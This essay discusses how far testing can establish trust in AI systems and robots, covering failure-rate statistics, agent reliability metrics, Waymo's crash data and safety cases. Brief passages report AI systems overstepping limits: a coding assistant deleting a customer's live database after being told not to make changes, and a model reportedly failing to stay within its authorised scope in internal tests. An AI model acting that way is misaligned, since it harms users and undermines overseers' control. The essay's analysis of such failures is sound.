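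Developers can ask a chatbot 30,000 questions fairly cheaply. A robot that needs six minutes per job, about as long as people took in the BEHAVIOR recordings, would have to work day and night for 125 days to do 30,000 jobs. It would need 34 years to show a failure rate below one in a million. The trials also have to resemble actual use and be independent of one another, so 30,000 rewordings of one question would not count as 30,000 trials.

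The numbers are far larger for cars, because people already drive many miles for each fatal accident. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. In the United States in 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the formula above, cars would need to drive

3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

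without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock did the same for injuries and crashes, and for two harder questions:

| Miles needed to show that | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
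| the rate is a particular figure, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| the rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 100 cars would need about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. Larger fleets, such as those of today's driverless taxi companies, would finish sooner but still have to drive as many miles. The human death rate used for comparison also changes over time. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone can't establish how safe the cars are before people start using them. That is right for deaths, but their figures are much more encouraging for crashes, since the 100 cars could drive 1.6 million miles in a month. So the failures developers can measure before release are the common, mostly minor ones.

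Littlewood and Strigini worked out a more general limit. Suppose you know nothing about a program except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, and that its failure rate is constant. The probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is then

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has about a 99% chance of lasting another 10 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000, and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. In general, a program that has run without failure for some time has a roughly even chance of lasting that long again.

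Civil aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a flight system that just met this target would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. To show by testing alone that a system has even odds of running for a billion hours without such a failure, engineers would have to test it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

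But engineers normally know more about a system than its test record. They can calculate the load a bridge must bear and build it to carry several times that. They can keep a design simple, or change a trusted one only slightly. Littlewood and Strigini accept all of this as evidence, but argue that it is weaker for software. A bridge that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, whereas a program can work on one input and fail on another that is almost the same. Chatbots have this problem too. In the car-wash experiments, a small change of wording could reverse the answer.

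A developer's good record doesn't help as much as one might hope either. If ten earlier products all turned out to be extremely reliable, and we know nothing else, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one a chance of

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 92%

That leaves a one in twelve chance that it isn't, even if the new product is as similar to the old ones as they were to one another.

Finding and fixing faults also has diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one military-style command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. This is a serious problem for AI systems that companies replace every few months, because testing a version enough to justify trust in it may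 take longer than the version is in use.

### Why people misjudge what a system can do

People rely on new colleagues without first testing them on thousands of tasks. If an accountant does a difficult tax return well, you assume that they can also add up a column of figures. Mitchell argues in The Yale Review that this inference works because one human skill often predicts similar skills, and that AI systems lack this regularity. People call AI ability "jagged", meaning that a system may do very well on one problem and fail on another that looks much the same.

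Exams for people depend on the same regularity. Bar examiners give a would-be lawyer a limited number of questions and assume that the answers reflect a wider ability and that the candidate hasn't memorised a large part of the internet. Both assumptions may be false for a language model, so its mark is weaker evidence of how it would do as a lawyer.

Uneven abilities are mainly a problem when people can't predict them. Human abilities are uneven too, but we have a lifetime's experience of how they go together, so we don't assume that an excellent physicist can repair a car. Nor are we surprised that a pocket calculator can only do arithmetic, although its abilities are even more uneven than a chatbot's.

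Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. They asked survey participants how likely a model was to get a certain question right, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and asked whether this changed their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 types of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

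For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change people's estimate of whether the other would be answered correctly. When their estimates did change, they followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict fairly well. For example, a right answer about human rights raised expectations for related questions, but a right answer about a television comedy didn't raise expectations for arithmetic. Wrong answers were more likely than right ones to change people's estimates.

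These inferences are sensible, but they often fail for language models. In one puzzle, football players swap positions several times and the model has to say where one of them ends up. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, answered correctly about a player called Claire. People who saw this became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle about Alice, but it got that one wrong.

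Vafa and colleagues then scored how well eight models matched people's expectations. For a single question, let y be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, and let b be the probability that people give to a correct answer. The score is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where a larger α gives more weight to the questions that the model gets wrong. They divide the total by the highest total possible for that model. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest when both kinds of question had equal weight, at 0.569. When wrong answers counted 99 times as much, as they might for medical advice, it scored lowest, at 0.379. Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, people can become overconfident about the largest models and get worse results from them.

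That conclusion is too strong. With so much weight on wrong answers, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions a model gets wrong. People's doubt was therefore only about one percentage point lower for GPT-4 than for Alpaca, a difference that could be chance with 500 sampled pairs of questions. The division also removes any credit for making fewer mistakes, which is GPT-4's main advantage. The figures are better evidence of a problem that all eight models share. On questions a model was going to get wrong, people gave it roughly a 60% chance of being right. Companies have since replaced all of these models, and people have had more practice with chatbots, so the figure may have changed.

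### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Even if people can't easily predict a system's mistakes, researchers can measure how predictable they are. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, meaning the models could take actions such as browsing the web or changing a booking. The models dated from early 2024 to mid-2026 and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One test, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve websites and files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. The full set had too many errors for anyone to measure a small failure rate with it.

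They measured consistency by running each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²

Two agents can both be right 60% of the time without being equally reliable. If one always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest, its users soon learn what to give it. If the other succeeds three times out of five on every task, its users can't rely on it for any of them. An agent's consistency score on a task is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five, so only the first agent averages 1. Consistency was low for all 15 models, even though Rabanser and colleagues turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers wherever they could.

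Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run. But the consistency score counts consistent failure as much as consistent success, so some small models may have scored well because they failed the same tasks every time.

The researchers measured robustness by comparing accuracy before and after harmless changes. Most models coped well when a tool returned an error or when a database listed its fields in a different order. Surprisingly, some did noticeably worse when the researchers only rephrased the request, and the newest models were only modestly better at this. This sensitivity to wording fits what Jo found with the car-wash question.

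To measure predictability, researchers asked each agent after a task how confident it was. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests, gets 900 right, and reports 90% confidence every time. Its confidence is accurate on average, which is called good calibration. But a manager with time to check 200 of the requests would have to choose them at random, and would find only about 20 of the 100 mistakes. If the agent gave its lowest confidence to the requests it got wrong, the manager could find all 100 by checking the 200 answers with the lowest confidence. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Agents have generally become better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

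Severity needs its own measure, because a misnamed folder and a deleted database both count as one failure. (In 2025, a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it not to make changes.) Rabanser and colleagues had a language model look for broken rules in each agent's work and rate the harm. They then calculated

risk = probability of breaking a rule × average severity when it does

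Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations weren't severe. The most common were incorrect charges and refunds. The researchers left violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous the other 1% would look fine on average.

That overall score improved only a little over 24 months, moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. Part of this gap comes from what the score measures. Two ninths of it depends on whether an agent takes the same steps and uses the same resources each time, which many users won't care about if the result is right. Another two ninths depends on how agents cope with tool errors and changed formats, where most models were already near the maximum. The separate results for consistency and rephrasing are therefore better evidence of a problem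 than the overall score. Neither the airline tasks nor GAIA involves physical objects, so the study doesn't show how consistent robots are. However, the BEHAVIOR entry that would have doubled its score by keeping its best attempts seems to have been inconsistent too.

### When an imperfect system is good enough

People also make mistakes, and it would be unreasonable to ask more of a machine than of the person it replaces. Kalra and Paddock cite official estimates that human error causes more than 90% of crashes in the United States, where about 32,000 people a year were dying in them. They warn that a test can also wrongly fail a car that is safer than human drivers, and that people would keep dying while they waited for it. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that human surgeons are known to be quite failure-prone, so a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients.

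An AI model that matches people's average success rate could still carry a much greater risk of many accidents at once. One driver's bad habit affects that driver's car, but a company can install the same model in a million cars or kitchens. If the model can't recognise a certain hazard, every copy has the same weakness.

Many uses also tolerate a high error rate. If a chatbot suggests ten ways to arrange a small kitchen and three wouldn't work, the user can ignore those three. Rabanser and colleagues point out that programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants that were still quite unreliable, because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. An unreliable assistant is useful only as long as checking its work is easier than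 doing the job. You can quickly see that a suggested table is too wide for the door, but to check a long calculation of how much weight a shelf can bear, you might have to redo it.

A known error rate is easier to manage than an unknown one. Once the café owner knows that the robot breaks 30% of wine glasses, she can have her staff carry those and let the robot carry the mugs, which lowers its failure rate to 0.1%. She could also switch to plastic glasses. Similarly, a factory can fence off a robot arm and give it only parts of a known shape. These measures work only if people know which cases are risky and can keep them away from the system.

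A household robot left alone with a toddler and a hot stove will meet situations that nobody planned for, and one mistake could cause an injury that no retry can undo. The same is true of an AI system that sets drug doses without a nurse or doctor checking them, or one that flies a passenger aircraft by itself. The acceptable failure rate in these jobs is so low that developers can't confirm it by testing before release, and current agents are too inconsistent for anyone to assume they meet it. A good test score is therefore not enough to justify using today's systems unsupervised in such jobs.

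## Can a system be trusted without understanding?

People already depend on many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century without being sure why it helps. Sailors steered by the compass for hundreds of years before anyone could explain why the needle points north. A blind person can cross a busy town with a guide dog, though nobody fully understands how the dog's brain works and the dog knows nothing about traffic law. All of these have a good record in familiar conditions, and most people think that is enough to depend on them. Anyone who says that AI systems need understanding before we can trust them has to explain why a good record isn't enough for AI.

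Plausible theories have often misled doctors. Surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial of beta-carotene and vitamin A early because the people taking them had more cancer and more deaths than those who weren't.

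A doctor who chooses a less accurate AI system because its reasoning is easier to follow may miss illnesses that the other system would have caught. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) report in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that some authors call this preference a "lethal prejudice", but they themselves reject the charge. The charge is fair only if the other system is more accurate for the doctor's own patients, which may be hard to know.

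### Relying on a system and trusting it

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "trust". The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguishes trusting people, which means depending on their good will towards you, from merely relying on them, which may mean counting on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he didn't keep his routine for their sake.

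In Baier's terms, people rely on a robot rather than trust it, just as they rely on aspirin or a compass, unless the robot can have good will. *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (Viehoff, 2023) explains that philosophers disagree about whether to extend the word "trust" to machines at all. Chatham House, a British research institute, argued in 2023 that AI systems can never be "trustworthy" in the sense that applies to people. But the critics' warnings about cars and household robots concern whether the machines will behave safely, which people can ask about anything they rely on.

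Baier's distinction between trust and reliance still matters because people build and run these machines. A passenger in a driverless taxi relies on the car, but also trusts the company to report crashes honestly and to take its cars off the road if they become dangerous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who monitor and constrain others rely on them without trusting them. So when nobody can be sure of a company's good will, inspections can partly take its place.

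### What a good record can justify

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend depending on medical AI whose inner workings nobody can follow. In their theory, computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, a doctor could accept a chemotherapy dose from a program without knowing how it arrived at the figure, given good evidence that the program is reliable. They list four sources of such evidence:

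- comparing the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- checking whether a result depends on some quirk of the model
- the history of successes and failures in building and using such programs
- the judgement of experts

Being right "most of the time" is too weak a standard for chemotherapy, since a program could get 90 doses in 100 right and still kill people. Durán and Jongsma partly allow for this by separating belief from action. Suppose a program correctly detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately to be safe, while another waits for symptoms to spare the baby the side effects. Both believe the program, but they can't decide what to do from its reliability alone. A 2025 review, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, similarly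 finds a compelling case against unexplained medical systems that act on their own, but not against all unexplained systems.

A record also covers only the conditions in which it was collected. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) imagine a program that learned to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes, the program will start to overestimate how serious their cancers are, and some patients may have operations they don't need. The error would be hard to notice, because once a surgeon has removed a tumour, nobody can tell that it would have been harmless. They also point out that aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data.

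Something similar nearly happened with a real neural network. Rich Caruana and colleagues studied a network that was better than the alternatives at predicting which pneumonia patients would die, and found that it ranked people with asthma as safer than average. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital data, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who needed less care would have withheld the treatment that was keeping those patients alive.

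Knowing how something works can warn people about such cases before anybody gets hurt. When shipbuilders switched from wood to iron, hulls began to pull compass needles away from north, so the compass's long record no longer applied. A captain who knew only the record had no reason to expect this, but somebody who knew that the needle responds to magnetism could predict the error and work out a correction. This argument is a good reply to the comparison with aspirin, because AI systems are likely to encounter new conditions often. But a record remains good evidence while conditions stay the same, and people can often check whether they have.

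### Our understanding of the system and its understanding of the world

The compass example is about people's understanding of a tool, while Marcus's argument about world models is about a tool's understanding of the world. People often confuse the two when they argue about AI. People safely rely on both pocket calculators and guide dogs for limited jobs. Engineers fully understand calculators, which understand nothing themselves, while guide dogs know a lot about kerbs and cars, but nobody fully understands how the dogs work.

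Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that people need to understand a system to trust it. He thinks engineers can draw conclusions beyond their tests only if they have a theory of the device that is simple enough to reason with. If a program multiplies numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin, and it passes 120 tests, Worden says we know only that it works in those 120 cases. He thinks neural networks have the same problem, because the only full theory of one is a list of billions of connection strengths, and nobody can use the list to predict an answer except by running the network.

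Worden concludes that nobody can certify an AI system without a tractable theory of the whole system, including its world model. He would accept a network that nobody understands if an outer layer could block any harmful output. He wants that layer to contain a world model written as ordinary software or explicit symbols, so that engineers can prove things about it.

Worden's claim about testing is too strong. If a tester picks 120 multiplications at random from those that users will need, and all the answers are right, the failure rate is probably below 3/120, or 2.5%. Worden is right that no number of tests could convince us that the whole table was correct if we began with almost no confidence in it, but somebody who can tolerate a few mistakes doesn't need the whole table to be correct. His claim does hold for cases unlike those tested. Tests on numbers below 1,000, for example, don't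 show whether the answers for larger numbers are right.

People can also have a useful theory of a network without listing its parameters. Beckmann and colleagues, for example, worked out why their taxi network got lost on long trips and used that explanation to reduce its mistakes. But the explanation is far from a proof of safety, and their network was tiny compared with a frontier model.

A world model inside a neural network wouldn't satisfy Worden, because people might not be able to read it. He quotes Marcus's claim that "without world models, you cannot achieve reliability". But a system could have an excellent world model and its developers could still have no way to show that it does. And engineers can show that a steel fence will contain a robot arm with no world model. So evidence that a system lacks understanding doesn't settle whether people understand it well enough to depend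 on it.

Worden also accepts that a self-driving taxi is a safe use of a neural network if it drives more safely than people and nobody can sabotage it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim about testing, because anyone who expects a taxi to drive safely tomorrow is extrapolating from how it has driven so far.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis are a good test of how much trust a track record can justify, because they use neural networks, drive among people they could injure, and have covered a long distance. In 2023, Chatham House wrote that repeated failures in unfamiliar conditions had kept companies from deploying driverless cars at scale. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas by the end of June 2026.

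Waymo compares its own crashes with police-reported crashes involving human drivers in the same counties. Its figures come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo leaves freeways out of the human figures and weights them toward the areas where its cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them.

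| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The intervals follow from the number of crashes that Waymo's figures imply. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injury or death, a reduction of 94.8%:

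expected at the human rate = 55 / 0.948 ≈ 58

Waymo's own = 58 − 55 = 3

With only three crashes, the true rate could be much higher or lower than the observed rate. The intervals allow for this but not for errors in the human figures.

Some of Waymo's local results mean very little. In Atlanta it reports 100% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 such crashes over the same distance. At the human rate, Waymo would have had a probability of e^(−1.9), or about 15%, of having none. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison even over Waymo's entire distance. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would have been only about three.

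Part of the reduction in injuries has nothing to do with driving. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at 167 of the more serious driverless crashes from several companies and found that 87 of the driverless cars had been empty. When the car was occupied, 44% of crashes injured somebody, compared with 28% of all 167. If the same were true of Waymo's whole record, it would have had about 1.56 times as many injury crashes with somebody always on board. Raising Waymo's rate by that much, and removing the correction for crashes that people don't report, gives

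Waymo: 0.67 × 1.56 ≈ 1.05

human drivers: 3.77 × 0.68 ≈ 2.56

On these rough figures, Waymo's rate is still 59% lower.

Another objection is that the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, that does compare Waymo with newer cars. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than people in recent cars with driver-assistance technology, and 92% fewer than drivers overall.

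*Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), an outside study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers in the same places, with 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Because companies must report even minor scrapes to NHTSA, the researchers had to judge which crashes a typical person would have reported to the police. Carrier Management (2026) reports that they kept 22% of the 736 crashes they considered, some of which involved other companies' cars.

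However, the companies write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang had a language model read such descriptions. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the driverless car hit the other, but the model identified this from the descriptions in only 7. Many descriptions also left out that the police were involved, so IIHS may have missed some reportable crashes. But it would have had to miss more than two Waymo crashes for every one it counted to cancel out the whole difference.

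Results varied by city. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* gives crash reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for what counts as reportable may explain the weaker San Francisco result. In Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this covers only about 555,000 miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes over that distance.

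This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do on the streets where they drive. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) quotes Teoh limiting the conclusion to "the areas they operate". But Waymo's record has held up fairly well in new cities so far. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five areas, compared with 1.95 to 6.71 for human drivers. We can infer little about other companies from this evidence, because only Waymo had published the mileage needed for a comparison.

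### School buses, a power cut and floods

Crash figures leave out dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a crash. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. Drivers have to stop because a child may step out from behind the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, and in December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars by sending them an update. The Austin school district said its buses had recorded further violations after an earlier fix. The National Transportation Safety Board began its own inquiry in January 2026.

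Human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. But the problem could be missing from Waymo's good crash record, because its cars rarely meet a stopped school bus and passing one rarely leads to a crash.

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind. Some cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service. California's Public Utilities Commission looked into the incident, and Waymo changed the software so that its cars would take account of a power cut.

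This could overwhelm the staff. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes a minute. That is 1,000 minutes of work an hour, enough for about 17 people. If a power cut makes every car send a question every five minutes, the company needs 200 people.

Claims Journal also links to a report that Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars couldn't handle floods. Judging whether a flooded street is safe takes an understanding of everyday physics, since it's hard to see how deep the water is or what state the road is in. Waymo could keep passengers out of deep water without its cars solving that problem, by taking the cars off the streets.

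### How limits and human help support trust

A safety record applies to conditions like those in which it was collected, so Waymo tries to keep its cars in such conditions. It maps streets in detail before offering rides on them. The map shows where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights should be, so the car has less to work out for itself. If its sensors detect something that doesn't match the map, that suggests something has changed.

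Limiting where a system operates also reduces how much evidence people need to trust it. Worden points out that because a steam locomotive runs on rails, nobody has to assess how safe it would be in a field or on a beach. Waymo says that none of its current cities gets much snow, so a service confined to them needs little evidence about driving in snow. But a map boundary is a weaker guarantee than rails, because a car can stay on the same streets and still encounter a flood or a power cut.

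Remote staff help with unusual situations by answering questions sent by the car, which continues to drive itself. This works well when questions are rare and come from different cars at different times. During the power cut, a single cause left many cars needing help at once, and there was not enough help available.

A company can use a recall to correct the same fault in every car, which no regulator can do for human drivers. But a bad update would also reach every car, and each change makes the old driving record somewhat less relevant. Insurers face this problem when a company extends its service to new areas and they have to decide how much the old mileage should count there.

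These measures reduce how much a car has to understand about the world and limit the damage when it gets something wrong, but they don't improve its understanding.

### Why understanding doesn't guarantee good conduct

Better understanding of the physical world wouldn't by itself make a system trustworthy either. A burglar may understand locks as well as a locksmith does. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said this was because the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised during internal tests. This was a failure of conduct. The model may have misunderstood its limits, or it may have represented them correctly and exceeded them anyway, but better knowledge of physics would not have fixed either problem.

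Baier describes a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. He may be kind and good with children, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because the parents left him in charge of the child, not the walls. Baier therefore treats trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B with C. People who give a task to an AI system also need to specify C, including what the system may change without asking. Baier says that normal people can pick up cues about the limits of what someone has entrusted to them, but developers can't yet assume that an AI system will do so.

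A world model can help enforce such limits, because a safety check has to predict what an action will do before deciding whether to block it. But people still have to decide which results are unacceptable. Worden argues that the model would also have to cover people and society. A check that predicted only the movements of objects would not stop a system from paying the wrong person.

### A safety case for limited trust

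A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says it makes one before releasing new software, and later uses its crash figures to check whether the process worked. The argument has to come first because new software has no driving record of its own. Worden notes that a safety case normally sets upper limits on risk and does not promise zero risk.

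For a driverless taxi service, the claim might be that it puts passengers and other people at no more risk than human drivers would on the same streets. A short case for that claim would have to show the following:

1. The company has stated where and in what weather the cars may drive, and it stops the service when conditions go beyond those limits.
2. Cars with this software, or a version very close to it, have driven far enough in those conditions to show that they injure people no more often than human drivers do. The company admits that its evidence about deaths is weaker.
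3. People outside the company can get the mileage and crash data and repeat the comparison.
4. The company counts broken traffic laws and near misses as well as crashes, and it has deliberately tested rare dangers such as stopped school buses.
5. A car that can't handle a situation can stop without creating a new danger, and there are enough remote staff for an event that affects the whole fleet.
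6. The driving system can't extend its own operating area, loosen its own limits or override an order to stop.
7. After a major software change or a move to a new city, the company collects new evidence under human supervision before it removes the driver.
8. A regulator can suspend the service, and the company has said in advance what would make it do so itself.

Nothing on this list requires the cars to understand the world as people do. Public evidence supports Waymo's claim about injuries fairly well. The school buses exposed a gap in how Waymo dealt with rare dangers, and the power cut exposed another in its remote help.

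Such a case would be much harder to make for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer can't list the situations in which people will ask it for advice. A company could more easily make one for a chatbot that answers questions about a single model of washing machine and refers anything about exposed wiring to an electrician.

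## Would trustworthy systems need fundamental advances, and which?

Trusting a chatbot that only answers questions about one washing machine doesn't require a new kind of AI. A robot that has to work in any kitchen is a harder case, because nobody can test it in every kitchen and its owner has to depend on how it handles unfamiliar things. LeCun thinks such a robot needs to predict the results of its actions, Marcus wants explicit models of the world combined with neural networks, and several groups are building simulated worlds where machines could practise. Many people at the largest AI companies expect bigger and better-trained versions of present systems to be enough. Any of these approaches might produce a more capable robot, but it is less clear that they would give its owner better reasons to trust it.

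### What counts as a fundamental advance?

An advance in AI is fundamental if more data, more computing power and ordinary engineering would not have led to it. The jet engine was fundamental in this sense, because engineers could not have produced it by improving the piston engine. People disagree, even in hindsight, about which changes were ordinary engineering.

*AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) describes three common views. Some researchers think current designs need only more computing power, data and refinement. Others would keep the same networks but train them to reason at length, and a third group thinks the networks themselves have to change. Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, are hard to classify. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A\*I* counts them and tool use as major advances since GPT-4, and asks where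 AI would be if people had decided three years earlier that they needed nothing else. Someone who always expected scaling to work can count the same changes as part of scaling.

It is also hard to say whether LeCun's systems count as a fundamental advance. Like language models, they are neural networks that learn by predicting missing information, and they differ mainly in what they predict and how they choose actions. Whether a change is called fundamental matters less for trust than whether it gives people better evidence about how a system will behave in untested cases.

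### What researchers expect from scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed researchers for its *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. According to TechSpot, 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, systems that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.

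The Decoder reports that 67% of the respondents came from universities and 53% from North America. A post by Teun van der Weij puts the share from companies at 19%. The survey therefore includes relatively few of the people who build the largest models. Those people know more about what scaling has achieved, but they also have more to gain from saying that it works.

The question covered all current approaches, so a respondent could have doubted LeCun's systems as much as language models. It was also about AGI rather than trust. A taxi service can deserve trust without being close to AGI, and a system that does most jobs well could still fail unpredictably. The respondents answered before any of the 2026 models existed, and some may have changed their minds since.

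Newer forecasts mostly address when AGI will arrive, not whether present methods will lead to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under researchers' direction, describes the limits of current approaches as a main cause of disagreement. It notes that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risks. Another survey is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement.

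### LeCun's proposal: predict the result, then act

LeCun's design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. V-JEPA 2 learned from video to fill in hidden parts of a clip, but this didn't teach it to predict the effects of a robot's movements. So Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a second network on just under 62 hours of video of a remotely controlled robot arm. This network received the latent representation of the current picture and the change in the gripper's position, angle and opening over the next quarter of a second, and learned to predict the latent representation of the next picture. The complete system is called V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

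To give the robot a job, a person shows it a picture of the result they want. The system then looks for the action a with the smallest error:

error(a) = ‖ P(a, s, z) − z_goal ‖₁

Here z and z_goal are the latent representations of the current picture and the goal picture, s is the gripper's current state, and P is the network's prediction of what the camera will show after the action. Each representation contains 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers. Suppose that it contained only two, that the current picture was (1, 1) and that the goal was (4, 1). One planning step might look like this:

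| Possible move | Predicted representation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm left | (−0.5, 1.0) | 4.5 + 0 = 4.5 |
| 3 cm right | (2.5, 1.2) | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 |
| 6 cm right | (3.8, 1.1) | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 |
| 6 cm right and 3 cm up | (3.7, 2.0) | 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 |

The robot would move 6 cm to the right, take another picture and plan again. The real planner starts with 800 random moves, keeps the best and tries similar ones, for ten rounds. In one example from Assran and colleagues, the gripper needed to move 10 cm, but the error was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in the right direction. A robot that plans again after every move can correct such a mistake, because the next picture will show the remaining distance.

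They tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, and compared it with Octo, a model that copies recorded movements. The table shows the percentage of successes in 20 trials per task.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
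| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

This is good evidence that a robot can act by predicting results, with very little robot data. But it is odd that the robot did much better at the whole job than at grasping alone, because it has to grasp a box before placing it. Success may have depended heavily on the starting positions or the goal pictures.

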